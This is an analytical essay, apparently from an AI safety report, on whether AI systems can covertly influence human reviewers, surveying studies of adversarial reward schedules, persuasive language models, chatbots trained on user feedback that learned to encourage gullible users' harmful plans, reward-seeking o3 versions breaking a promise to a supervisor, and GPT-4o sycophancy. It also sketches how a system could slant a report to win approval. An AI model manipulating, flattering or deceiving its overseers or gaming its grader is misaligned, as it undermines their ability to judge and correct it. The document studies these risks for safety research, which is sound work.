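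Simulations suggested how the adversary steered players toward the target. It first rewarded the target on trial after trial. Once the simulated player had settled on the target, the adversary rewarded it less often to save some rewards for later, and used up the other option's rewards on trials when the player was choosing the target. If the player strayed, it briefly rewarded the target more often. It also adapted to players who tended to alternate. Such a player would try the other option, get no reward and go straight back to the target, so the adversary assigned a reward to the other option on the trial when the player went back. A fixed schedule can exploit habits that most players share, but it can't time its rewards to one player's habits in this way.

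The experiment had no fixed schedule for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the adversary gained by observing its players. It does confirm that the value of observation depends on a good model of the player. In simulations, the adversary trained on the human data got a Q-learner to choose the target only 55.2% of the time, and the one trained on a Q-learner got the simulated humans to choose it only 58.1% of the time. Each succeeded over 73% of the time against the kind of player it was trained on. The adversary was also less successful with real people than with simulated humans, who chose the target 76.4% of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people they tested may have differed from the people whose data they used. They also warn that an adversary can push people into situations that the original data did not cover, where the learner model's predictions may be poor.

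The go/no-go task tested whether an adversary could influence people without observing them. People saw 350 shapes in quick succession and had to press the space bar for one kind, which made up 90% of the shapes, and hold back for the other. The adversary tried to cause as many mistakes as possible, but could only choose when the rare shapes appeared. It received the current trial number and the count of each kind of shape already used, but no information about the person.

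People made 11.7 errors on average when the adversary arranged the shapes and 9.5 when the order was random, an increase of about 23%. In the random condition, people had been more likely to press wrongly as the task went on, probably because they were tiring or getting used to pressing. The adversary put more of the rare shapes in the later trials, but still spread them out, because people who see many in a row become alert to them. It learned to exploit this shared weakness, and when to do so, entirely by practising on a simulation.

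The effect is small in absolute terms, roughly two extra mistakes per person. Dezfouli and colleagues point out that an adversary can't do much when all it controls is the order of two shapes. They excluded anyone who made 32 errors or more, so the figures describe people who were paying reasonable attention.

Comparing the two extra errors with the 20 percentage points in the choice task does not show that observation makes influence much stronger. The tasks used different measures and gave the adversary different powers, and neither included both an adversary that could observe the player and one that could not. In both tasks, the adversary learned from a model of other people and had never encountered the people it went on to influence. In the choice task, it used observation to track where a particular player was in the game, but it already knew from the model how players tend to react.

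In the trust game, an investor receives 20 units in each of ten rounds and may send any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much of the tripled sum to return. People played the investor and the adversary played the trustee. When trained to earn as much as possible, the adversary repaid generously in the early rounds and much less once people had come to trust it. In the last round, when it had nothing more to gain from their trust, it repaid nothing.

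Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. If the investor sent 10 units, for example, the adversary would return about a third of the resulting 30, which left each player with about 20. This adversary also began with high repayments when investments were low, because a fair division was possible only if people invested enough. Both adversaries received the same information, used the same kind of learner model, and tended to change people's behaviour by building trust. The researchers had rewarded them for different outcomes, which is consistent with the earlier conclusion that feedback alone does not make influence manipulative.

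### Who can be steered

The averages hide large differences between people. Some of RaCaS's players chose the target nearly every time, while others hardly favoured it. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues looked for the source of such differences, using a choice task and a go/no-go task like those of Dezfouli and colleagues. They fitted very small neural networks to people's behaviour and examined how each person's preferences tended to settle. A person's earlier behaviour predicted how much an adversary could later shift them (correlation −0.60). About 36% of people resisted, and these people had been nearly indifferent between the options at the start.

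George and colleagues want to use this method to protect people. A company or regulator could fit such a network to records of each user's behaviour and look for changes that suggest someone is using rewards to steer that user. But a manipulator could also use the method on records from before an interaction to help pick out the people who are easiest to influence, and would not need to observe them during it.

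This would matter less to a system that needs one particular reviewer to approve its report, because it cannot choose the reviewer. Differences in susceptibility also don't mean that the system would gain by adapting, since the same schedule may still be the best choice for everyone. The players who alternated are better evidence that adaptation helps, since the adversary treated them differently from players who stayed with one option.

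### Images and a card trick

The adversaries and the CATIE schedule all drew on records of how people had behaved in similar tasks, but some changes to photographs influence people even though their designers worked them out entirely on machines. Engineers have known for years that slightly altering a picture's pixels can make an image-recognition network mistake one thing for another. People usually see no difference, so many researchers concluded that the networks had a weakness that people don't share.

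Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether pictures altered to mislead neural networks could also mislead people. They designed each alteration to work on several networks at once, expecting that this would make it more likely to work on people. They then showed each picture for about a fifteenth of a second and asked people to choose between two categories, such as cat and dog or snake and spider. In some trials the picture belonged to neither category, so both answers were wrong, but people still tended to pick the category that the alteration targeted.

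In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) let people look at images for as long as they liked, because a short glimpse might make anyone unreliable. They made two versions of the same photograph, altering one so that a network would classify it as a cat, for instance, and the other so that the network would classify it as something else. They then asked people which version looked more like a cat, even though the photograph might contain nothing resembling a cat or the other object. People picked the version with the cat alteration more often than chance would predict, even when the researchers had changed no pixel by more than 2 levels on a scale of 0 to 255. The effect was small, and many people would have felt that they were guessing.

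Nobody used people's reactions to design these alterations, so the influence was open-loop. It didn't come from a model of human behaviour either, although the networks had learned from photographs labelled by people, which gave them some indirect information about how people see. The experiments concern perception, and a tendency to see a trace of a cat in a photograph is very different from approving a bad transit plan. Still, they are evidence against the assumption that a system has to know about people, or see their responses, before its output can affect their judgements in ways they don't notice.

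Stage magicians use fixed influence. In a trick that the British performer Derren Brown made famous, the magician asks someone to think of a playing card and tries to make them think of the three of diamonds. The magician tells them to imagine the card in vivid colours, which suggests a red one, and traces a diamond shape in the air while describing an imaginary screen. The magician then draws little threes with a finger while mentioning the numbers in the card's corners, and points three times to where the symbols would be. The words and gestures follow a script, and the magician does not need to learn anything about the person beforehand.

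In *Influencing choices with conversational primes*, Pailhès and Kuhn (2020) tried the trick on 90 people, using live performances and a video. About 18% named the three of diamonds, compared with about 2% expected if people picked cards at random. About 39% named a three of some suit, compared with 8% at random. Those who named the three of diamonds generally felt they had chosen freely and seldom mentioned the gestures when asked for their reasons.

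The 2% baseline is only rough, because people favor certain cards, such as the ace of spades and the queen of hearts. Unlike a video, a magician on stage can see the audience and could adjust to it. More than four in five people chose a card other than the target, so the script would be a poor way to control one particular person's choice. It would be more useful to someone who could try it on many people and needed only some of them to comply.

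## Persuasion by language models with fixed text, conversation and personal data

Reward schedules and card tricks influence choices that people have little reason to care about, but language models can argue about policies, purchases and beliefs. Researchers have tested how well they persuade on tens of thousands of people. These studies often combine three factors that need to be considered separately: a live exchange, which lets the model observe the person at run time; data about the person, such as age or past opinions; and an instruction to persuade, which gives the model an incentive. A transit system that submits one report and hears nothing back lacks only the live exchange, so its risk depends on how well a model can persuade without one.

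### A conversation against a 200-word message

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue on a scale from 0 to 100. Most then discussed the issue for two to ten turns with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated the statements again. Some instead read a 200-word persuasive message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 and could not reply. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

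Conversation moved opinions further than the fixed message did, by 2.94 percentage points for GPT-4o and 3.60 for GPT-4.5. Hackenburg and colleagues describe these advantages as 41% and 52%. Those figures are relative to the fixed message, so they don't mean that half of the effect required a conversation. If $F$ is the effect of the fixed message, $C$ the effect of the conversation, $d$ the difference between them and $r$ that difference as a fraction of $F$, then

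$$F = \frac{d}{r}, \qquad \frac{F}{C} = \frac{1}{1+r}$$

| Model | Fixed message (points) | Conversation (points) | Fixed message as a share of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, calculated from the 41% | 7.2 | 10.1 | 71% |
| GPT-4o, using the stated effect of the message | 6.1 | 9.0 | 67% |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.9 | 10.5 | 66% |

GPT-4o has two rows because its figures are slightly inconsistent. In a later version of the paper, Hackenburg and colleagues give the message's effect as 6.1 points, and 2.94 is 48% of 6.1, not 41%. On either calculation, a short text achieved at least about two-thirds of the conversation's effect without any reply from the reader. Fixed schedules achieved a similar share in the laboratory choice tasks, but the two measures are so different that the similarity may be meaningless.

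Two smaller experiments found no clear advantage for conversation or customised messages over a single generic message. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 argued against people's views on immigration (1,862 participants) and school education (1,819). Depending on the group, it sent one generic message, sent one message customised to the person, argued over six turns, or held a six-turn "motivational interview", which encourages people to find their own reasons for changing their minds. Attitudes generally moved by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points.

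The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. If a generic message moves people by 3 points and conversation is 41% to 52% better, the difference is only 1.2 to 1.6 points. Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect differences above about 1.5 points, so they could have missed an advantage of the same relative size. Still, the single messages sometimes did better than the conversations, which is some evidence against such an advantage.

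The motivational interview was often the least effective approach, and on immigration it had no significant effect on attitudes. It also depended most on what the person said, because the model worked with whatever the person brought up and offered no new information or arguments. Listening and responding may not be enough to persuade people without them.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) also found no significant difference between eight one-shot set-ups and four interactive ones. However, it measured how persuasive language models were relative to human communicators, so a benefit of conversation would not appear if it were equal for both. Twelve set-ups are also too few to rule out a moderate difference.

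Adapting to someone can hinder persuasion. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) compared static statements, a standard chatbot and a personalised chatbot in discussions of 50 controversial topics with 266 people. Participants' opinions barely changed, while the chatbots' positions shifted more, moving closer to the participants' own. Personalisation increased both shifts.

### What else a conversation changes

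Where conversation is more persuasive than fixed text, the reason may be something other than the model fitting its answers to the person. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, conversations lasted an average of seven turns and nine minutes, whereas most adults can read 200 words in about a minute. People in a conversation therefore had more time to take in new facts. They also had to put their own views into words, and they may have paid more attention because something was answering them.

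The effect of information is the best documented. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned models one of eight persuasion strategies. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.60. Models told to use deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the listener's views, did worse than those told only to be persuasive.

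When the researchers compared the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The average conversation across the experiments contained 5.6 such claims, which at that rate would add about 1.7 points. So even if the fixed messages had contained no claims, the number of claims would explain only about half of conversation's advantage. This estimate is rough because the strategies differed in other ways and the models in the comparison may have made more claims than average.

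Some of the extra claims were false. When a newer version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. False claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion, since telling one model to fabricate information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. A reviewer who finds a transit report convincing because it is full of figures still has good reason to check them.

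Hackenburg and colleagues also made models more persuasive by using the reactions of earlier participants. They trained a version of GPT-4o as a *reward model*, a separate model that scores possible outputs, on 56,283 persuasive conversations. It learned to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies (20 in the third experiment), and the listener saw only the one with the highest score. If $h$ is the conversation so far and $r_1, \dots, r_k$ are the candidates, the system sent

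$$r^* = \arg\max_{r_i} \hat{\Delta}(h, r_i)$$

where $\hat{\Delta}$ is the predicted change in opinion.

Selecting replies with a reward model added 2.32 points to the open-source models' baseline persuasiveness of 7.3. A small model that could run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. The leading companies' models gained only 0.63 points on average, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. The open-source models made only 1.15 more claims per conversation, which would add about 0.35 points at the earlier rate, so the reward model probably favoured something besides the number of claims.

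The reward model was trained on data from earlier participants and used the current person's messages to score replies. A system that writes a single report and sees no conversation could still use a reward model to choose among drafts. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this, so nobody knows how much of the gain would remain.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating the effect of a live exchange from the effect of the amount of material in it. All the persuaders, human and AI, held live text conversations and could adapt to the replies. Ordinary members of the public moved opinions by 4.7 points, the best performers from an earlier persuasion tournament by 7.2, elite debaters by 8.3, and AI by about 12.9. The debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours on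 paid research. Since all the persuaders could observe the listener, observation can explain these differences only to the extent that some made better use of it.

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began almost immediately, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers restricted the AI to about the debaters' length and speed in a second experiment, it moved opinions by about 9.7 points, compared with about 13.8 for the unrestricted AI. The restricted AI no longer had an advantage over debaters who had practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place.

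The restricted and unrestricted AI had conversations with almost the same number of turns, and both could see every reply. Making the AI write less and more slowly therefore reduced the effect by about 30% without changing what it could observe. Replacing a conversation with a fixed message reduced the effect by roughly the same amount in the 2025 experiments, so differences in length and information might explain the whole reduction in those experiments.

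Another comparison, however, leaves open the possibility that the exchange itself makes an AI somewhat more persuasive. The restricted AI averaged about 51 words per reply and wrote only around 330 words in a typical conversation, not many more than the 200 in the fixed messages, yet it had a larger effect. The experiments used different issues and partly different models, so this does not show that adaptation caused the difference.

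### Reading someone else's conversation

An experiment could isolate the effect of adaptation by showing one person a conversation that a model had adapted to someone else. Suppose Anna and Ben both oppose a new tram line. Anna discusses it with a model for nine minutes, and Ben then reads her conversation at the same pace. He sees the same words, but the model's answers address her objections rather than his. Psychologists call this a yoked control, because Ben's experience depends on what Anna did. A third person with the same initial opinion reads a short fixed message.

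If $B$ is the effect of the borrowed conversation, the advantage of a live conversation over a fixed message divides into two parts:

$$C - F = (C - B) + (B - F)$$

The first part, $C - B$, is the benefit of responding to the actual listener. The second, $B - F$, comes from the extra length, time and information, and perhaps from the question-and-answer form. For GPT-4.5, the two parts add up to 3.6 points. Only about 1 of those points would depend on responding to the individual if borrowed conversations moved people by 9.5 points, but nearly all of them would if borrowed conversations moved people by 7 points.

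Unlike Anna, Ben would still have typed nothing. The researchers could ask him to answer each of the model's messages before he saw the next, but he would soon notice that the messages didn't respond to his answers. His irritation could make them less persuasive, which would make adaptation look more valuable than it is. Using both versions with many pairs of people would give a range for the benefit of adaptation.

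The result would be relevant to a system without run-time observation, because it could write something much like a borrowed conversation. For example, the transit system could end its report with twenty questions that reviewers commonly ask and a persuasive answer to each. A 200-word message is a poor proxy for what that system could do, because a fixed report can be long.

No published study of persuasion by language models appears to have used this control. In *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (Alavi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), participants read an essay, talked to a chatbot or played a text-based game about recycling or public transport. Each format did at least present the same five facts on the topic, such as that commuters can save over $10,000 a year by using public transport instead of driving. The chatbot did best on participants' own ratings and made the topic seem more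 important to them. This suggests that a conversation can be more persuasive even when it contains no additional facts.

However, people's impressions did not reliably match the formats' effects. Participants who played the game scored higher on a quiz a day later than those who read the essay, even though they thought they had learned less. The chatbot's higher ratings might therefore overstate its effect on what people believe or do.

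*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) used a different comparison and did not instruct the models to persuade. People discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which helped them reason but left the recommendation to them. The comparison group read an AI-written restatement of the dilemma in the same interface but could not reply. This keeps the influence of the AI label constant, but everyone in that group with the same dilemma read the same text, so nobody read a conversation adapted to someone else. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025), which studied persuasion in Hebrew, also compared live dialogue with one-time messages.

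| Experiment | What people read instead of having a conversation | What stayed the same | What still differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | A 200-word persuasive message | The model and the issue | Length, time, information, participation |
| Argyle and colleagues | One generic or customised message | The model and, broadly, the arguments | Length, time, participation |
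| Alavi and colleagues | An essay | The five facts | Control over order and pace, participation |
| *Deflecting the Value Compass* | A restatement of the dilemma | The AI label and the interface | Anything new that came up in conversation, participation |
| Borrowed conversation (proposed) | A conversation adapted to someone else | Facts, words and pace | Fit to the individual, and participation unless the reader also types |

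### Data about the listener

Task files can give a system information about its reader even if it receives no replies. Hackenburg and colleagues tested several ways of using such data. The simplest gave the model the participant's initial rating and a written explanation of it. Others trained persuading models or reward models on data that also included age, education, party affiliation and similar details. On average, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to a baseline of 8.5, an increase of about 5%, and no method added more than one point.

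That figure comes only from conversations. A model talking to someone can pick up much of what a profile would contain, so a profile might be more useful to a model that gets no reply. Argyle and colleagues tested this with their single messages, and the customised ones were about as persuasive as the generic ones. They acknowledge that other, harder-to-obtain information might have helped more.

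Both results make sense if the same arguments work best on most people, because knowing about the listener would then add little. For example, a strong argument about immigration may be strong for nearly everyone who can be persuaded.

A debate experiment by Francesco Salvi and others, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), suggests that personal data can matter more. GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents when it had personal information about the person it was debating, such as age, gender and political affiliation. Without that information, it had no clear advantage. All the debates were live, so the study did not test how persuasive GPT-4 is when it cannot receive replies. The study was far smaller than the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

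Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, designed a game in which knowing the listener should matter a great deal. A persuader tries to get a listener to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as public trust in AI or the speed of its development, and the listener likes some of these effects and dislikes others. The listener starts with only some of the facts and will choose the persuader's proposal after learning two specific others, but will prefer a different proposal if the persuader reveals everything.

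The persuader could see what the listener knew and wanted in some games, and had to ask or guess in others. The persuaders were OpenAI's model o3 and human volunteers. The listeners were a program that responded only to relevant facts, people acting on preferences the researchers had assigned them, or people acting on their own preferences.

| Listener | o3, listener's views hidden | o3, listener's views shown | Human persuaders, views hidden | Human persuaders, views shown |
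|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational program | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned preferences | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own preferences | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

When the program's views were hidden, o3 did no better than chance. It could get feedback by asking the program any question, which the program would answer truthfully, but it used the answers badly. In a typical game, o3 asked roughly five questions and revealed about five facts, whereas human persuaders asked six and revealed between two and three.

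o3 did much better with people than with the program, though it asked them only about one question every two games on average. It relied mostly on giving them a lot of information. Moore and colleagues calculated that o3's messages to the people with assigned preferences would have convinced the program in only 2% of the games with hidden views, yet they convinced the people in 51%. Some of these people volunteered what they wanted to know, so o3 may have learned more about them than its few questions suggest. They weren't necessarily being fooled, since their choices were at least as good, by their assigned preferences, as the program's would have been.

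When people acted on their own preferences, seeing their views in advance appears to have raised o3's success rate from 43% to 94%. But these figures come from only 23 and 18 games, and the difference is no longer statistically significant under looser rules for excluding games. The increase from 51% to 66% among people with assigned preferences was not significant either, so only the result with the program is clear.

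That result still shows how personal data could add far more than 0.43 points. In the game, a persuader who reveals too much loses, so it has to know which facts to leave out, whereas an extra supporting fact seldom hurts a political argument. Persuading a transit reviewer to choose one of several plans could be similar to the game, if a fact that wins over one reviewer would lead another to prefer a rival plan. Models newer than o3, which dates from April 2025, may also be better at finding out what a listener knows and wants.

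### The instruction to persuade

A conversation may have little effect on someone's choice if the model has no reason to influence it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The researchers used a search engine and five chatbot models, and promoted the sponsored books in different ways.

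| Interface | Treatment of sponsored books | People who chose one |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Listed first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot | Displayed first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot | Instructed to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% |
| Chatbot | Same instruction, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot | Instructed to persuade people and conceal the attempt | 40.7% |

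The difference between 22.4% and 61.2% comes from two changes. Replacing the search engine with a neutral chatbot added 4.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Instructing the chatbot to persuade added another 34.4 points. Both chatbots received the same kind of replies from shoppers, so seeing the replies made little difference until the model was also told to persuade.

Salvi and colleagues did not test a search page with equally slanted descriptions, so the experiment can't show how much of the 34.4 points required a conversation. The tactics that most strongly predicted the models' success were adding caveats to descriptions of the other books and describing those books briefly and flatly, both of which a fixed catalogue could do. Relating a sponsored book to the shopper's own tastes, which requires information about the shopper, predicted success less strongly.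 These are only associations, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation.

An AI system writing a transit report could use the same tactics by describing its preferred route warmly and at length, and giving each alternative two dull sentences and a warning. The reviewer might not notice. Only 22.3% of shoppers who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, as did 14.6% of those whose chatbot was told to hide its intent.

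An overseer's actions also matter more than their beliefs, and different kinds of persuasion may affect each. In the first study in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), people who had a persuasive conversation about a petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it than people who had discussed a neutral topic. Instructions to provide information had relatively larger effects on attitudes but not on actions, and the sizes of the effects on attitudes and actions were uncorrelated. Dense information, which was important in the political experiments, may therefore not be as important for a decision such as approving a plan.

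A chatbot that can observe a person and has been instructed to persuade them can still have very little effect if the subject rarely comes up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot for everyday purposes. After four weeks, they gave some participants a version with secret instructions to argue against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the conversation gave it a natural opening. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot for all eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income.

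The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues estimate that these effects would shift a yes-or-no vote on a monthly payment of $1,500 by about 1 and 21 percentage points.

The covert chatbot had far more opportunity to observe its users, but it never mentioned basic income to 40% of them. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, the average effect on them would be about 0.034 / 0.6 = 0.057 standard deviations, still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Those users heard about basic income in only a few conversations on average, usually in passing.

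This is reassuring about chatbots that try to slip politics into recipes and travel plans, but less reassuring about a system that reports to an overseer. A reviewer who opens a transit report has already agreed to read about the plan and has to decide on it. The system doesn't need to wait for a chance to raise the subject, and it can make its whole case in one document.

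## How human responses reach a system that cannot watch anyone

People's reactions to earlier reports may affect what a system writes in its next one, even if nobody replies to it. Developers may have trained the system on ratings, or kept it because testers preferred it to another version. Someone may have rewritten the task after a disappointing answer. The system's earlier work may also have changed the human behaviour it later learns from. None of these routes requires the system to observe the person who reads its next report.

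| Route | What returns | What it changes | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ratings | Scores or reactions, usually from many people | The system's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour | Hours to months |
| Choosing among versions | Which version people preferred | Which set of parameters goes into use | At each test or release |
| Revising the task text | Whatever the writer of the task includes | The system's input | At the next task |
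| Outputs that change later data | Records of behaviour that the system has already affected | The parameters or the input | When the system next receives new data |

### Training on ratings

Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart to a reply they like, and about one reply in 1,000 gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies would get hearts. They then used its predictions, along with scores for helpfulness and safety, to train the chatbot over one or two days. In a live test, a version trained with a small weight on predicted hearts received 9.7% more hearts than a version trained without them, and a version trained with a larger weight received 28% more.

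When training put too much weight on getting hearts from users, the chatbot began repeating lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often use a heart to end a conversation warmly, so saying goodbye was an easy way to get one. Because many users share that habit, the chatbot could exploit it with someone it had never encountered.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a faster loop at Cursor, which makes an AI-assisted code editor. The company releases a version of its coding model, converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model and tests it, all in about five hours. For another model, which suggests code as people type, Cursor needed only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step. A programmer's complaints in the morning could therefore help train the model she uses that afternoon. But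 they would be a tiny part of the data, so the new version would be fitted much more to Cursor's users in general than to her.

### What the model had to see

Training on many people's ratings can still teach a system to treat some of them differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on feedback from users simulated by another language model, which rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, they trained the model on the top-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the bottom-rated sixteenth as bad ones, then used the new model in the next round.

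In one setting, users asked a chatbot therapist about problems such as gambling, drinking or anger. Most users rated sensible advice highly, but some, whom the researchers called gameable, gave high ratings to encouragement. The model saw a profile of each user, which suggested that gameable users were gullible or dependent on the therapist and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In one example, a pharmacist wanted to take medication from work and sell it for gambling money, and the chatbot described the plan as "more like a temporary loan".

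Training taught the model which tactic worked on which kind of user, but the model needed a cue in its input to tell the users apart. In further tests, where half of the users were gameable, an arbitrary cue was enough. When the profiles differed only in the users' favourite colours, the model learned to target people who liked red, and it did so faster than with profiles that mentioned gullibility. When the researchers removed the profiles and made the users' messages hard to tell apart, the model struggled to distinguish the users in one-turn conversations but not in two-turn ones.

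An AI system that writes transit forecasts and receives no replies could still pick up a cue from its task files. Suppose one district's files have a red header, and that district's reviewers rated confident forecasts highly during training. The system might learn to write confident forecasts whenever it sees a red header, without representing the reviewers.

If nothing in the input distinguishes the users, the model has to treat them all alike, and exploiting a small minority seldom pays. Suppose flattery raises a gameable user's rating by four points and lowers anyone else's by one. If a proportion $p$ of users are gameable, flattering everyone raises the average rating only if

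$$4p > 1 - p$$

which means that more than 20% of users must be gameable. Removing the cues would therefore protect an unusual 2%, but it would not protect anyone from tactics that work on most people. Williams and colleagues expect the same of paid raters. A model usually has no information about the individual rater, so it can learn only tactics that work on raters on average. This is consistent with the earlier experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which a model trained on one group's preferences misled judges it had never encountered.

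These tests used simulated users, and the researchers deliberately chose settings in which bad behaviour could earn good ratings. The tests therefore can't show how often feedback from real users has this effect.

### Learning to satisfy the grader

Training on scores may also give a model a more general tendency to do whatever it believes will score well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this tendency in four versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from different stages of one training run without safety training. They use *grader* to mean the automated process that scores a model's outputs, not a person.

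The researchers changed the models' beliefs by training copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. Another set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave the models a programming task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that they needed to finish.

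| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The models' coding style changed in a similar way. For example, when the grader and another authority preferred different kinds of quotation marks, later versions followed the grader more often than earlier ones. Choices between authorities other than the grader, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less over the run. This makes it less likely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing the documents.

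These results matter for a system that cannot observe anyone at run time, because it can still learn what a grader rewards by reading. If a transit system had the same tendency and treated the transport office as its grader, it might adapt its reports after reading only the office's published guidance on approving plans. This extrapolates considerably from the experiment, which used mostly short programming tasks in a single training run. Højmark and colleagues also trained the beliefs into the model, because it might have recognised a preference stated in its instructions as a test.

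*Physics of RL* analyses a toy mathematical model and suggests that more varied training makes this tendency more likely to emerge. If so, training a system on only one technical subject may make the tendency less likely, regardless of what the system knows about people.

### Choosing the best of 16 versions

When developers repeatedly test and repair a system, they tend to favour versions whose faults they don't notice. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation in *Thoughts on Human Models*. They consider it weaker, and so less worrying, than optimisation inside the system, because a system with a model of its reviewers can use that model whenever it produces a design, whereas developers intervene only now and then.

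Suppose developers build 16 versions of the transit system, show the transport office a report from each, and keep the version whose report the office likes best. The office's choice supplies at most

$$\log_2 16 = 4 \text{ bits}$$

and less if one version was the likely winner from the start.

Suppose the ideal report for this office depends on 20 independent yes-or-no features, such as whether the costs come first and whether the maps are in colour. A random combination would get all 20 right about once in a million tries. Finding the right combination takes 20 bits of information, and the office's choice of one version out of 16 provides at most 4 bits, so developers would need at least five rounds with 16 new versions in each. They would probably need many more, because the office's choices would also depend on the quality of the routes and on chance.

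A system that could predict the office's preferences could choose among 16 drafts every time it wrote a report. If it wrote 1,000 reports a year and the developers compared versions once a month, it would make 1,000 such choices while they made 12. The system's choices would apply its existing predictions to every report, though they would provide no new information about the office. This supports Kumar and Garrabrant's view that pressure inside the system is stronger.

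The four-bit limit assumes that the developers learn only which version won. A complete ranking of the 16 versions could supply about 44 bits, and written comments could supply more. Even four bits can make a noticeable difference. If the versions' true approval rates followed a bell curve around 50%, with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the best of 16 would average about 59%.

Real developers have compared more versions than this. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena in the month before it released Llama 4. Choosing one of 27 supplies at most about 4.75 bits of information. Some companies could publish their best score and withhold the others, and Singh and colleagues showed that this distorts the rankings. A winning version may be better at the task, better at pleasing voters, or just lucky,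 and the score alone can't show which.

Choosing a version also means accepting traits that nobody was choosing for. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks such traits with the Price equation, which George Price introduced to describe how natural selection changes the frequency of genes. The part of the equation that describes selection is

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

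where $z$ measures a trait, $w$ is how often candidates with that trait survive, and bars mark averages. Suppose half of a system's drafts use confident language. The office accepts 60% of the confident drafts and 40% of the others, only because the confident ones happen to contain better routes. The covariance is 0.05 and the average acceptance rate is 0.5, so confident drafts make up 10 percentage points more of the accepted drafts than of the originals. Training on the accepted drafts would then make the system more confident, although the office never cared about tone.

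Developers can also replace the human judges with a prediction of what they would choose. Han and colleagues used their heart predictor to score ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. The scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how many hearts real users gave those versions. Developers can use such a predictor to compare any number of versions without showing them to anyone, or to reward a model thousands of times during training. When they use it as a reward, Kumar and Garrabrant's point about frequency no longer favours the outer loop, because approval, or at least a good imitation of it, affects the system at every training step.

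Approval can also influence how a system is trained and whether it is released. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 included a new reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI concluded that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the new version behaved slightly oddly, but users in a small trial liked it, and OpenAI released it. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The trial was a poor check on the training because both relied on what users liked. Kumar and Garrabrant had warned about this loss of independence.

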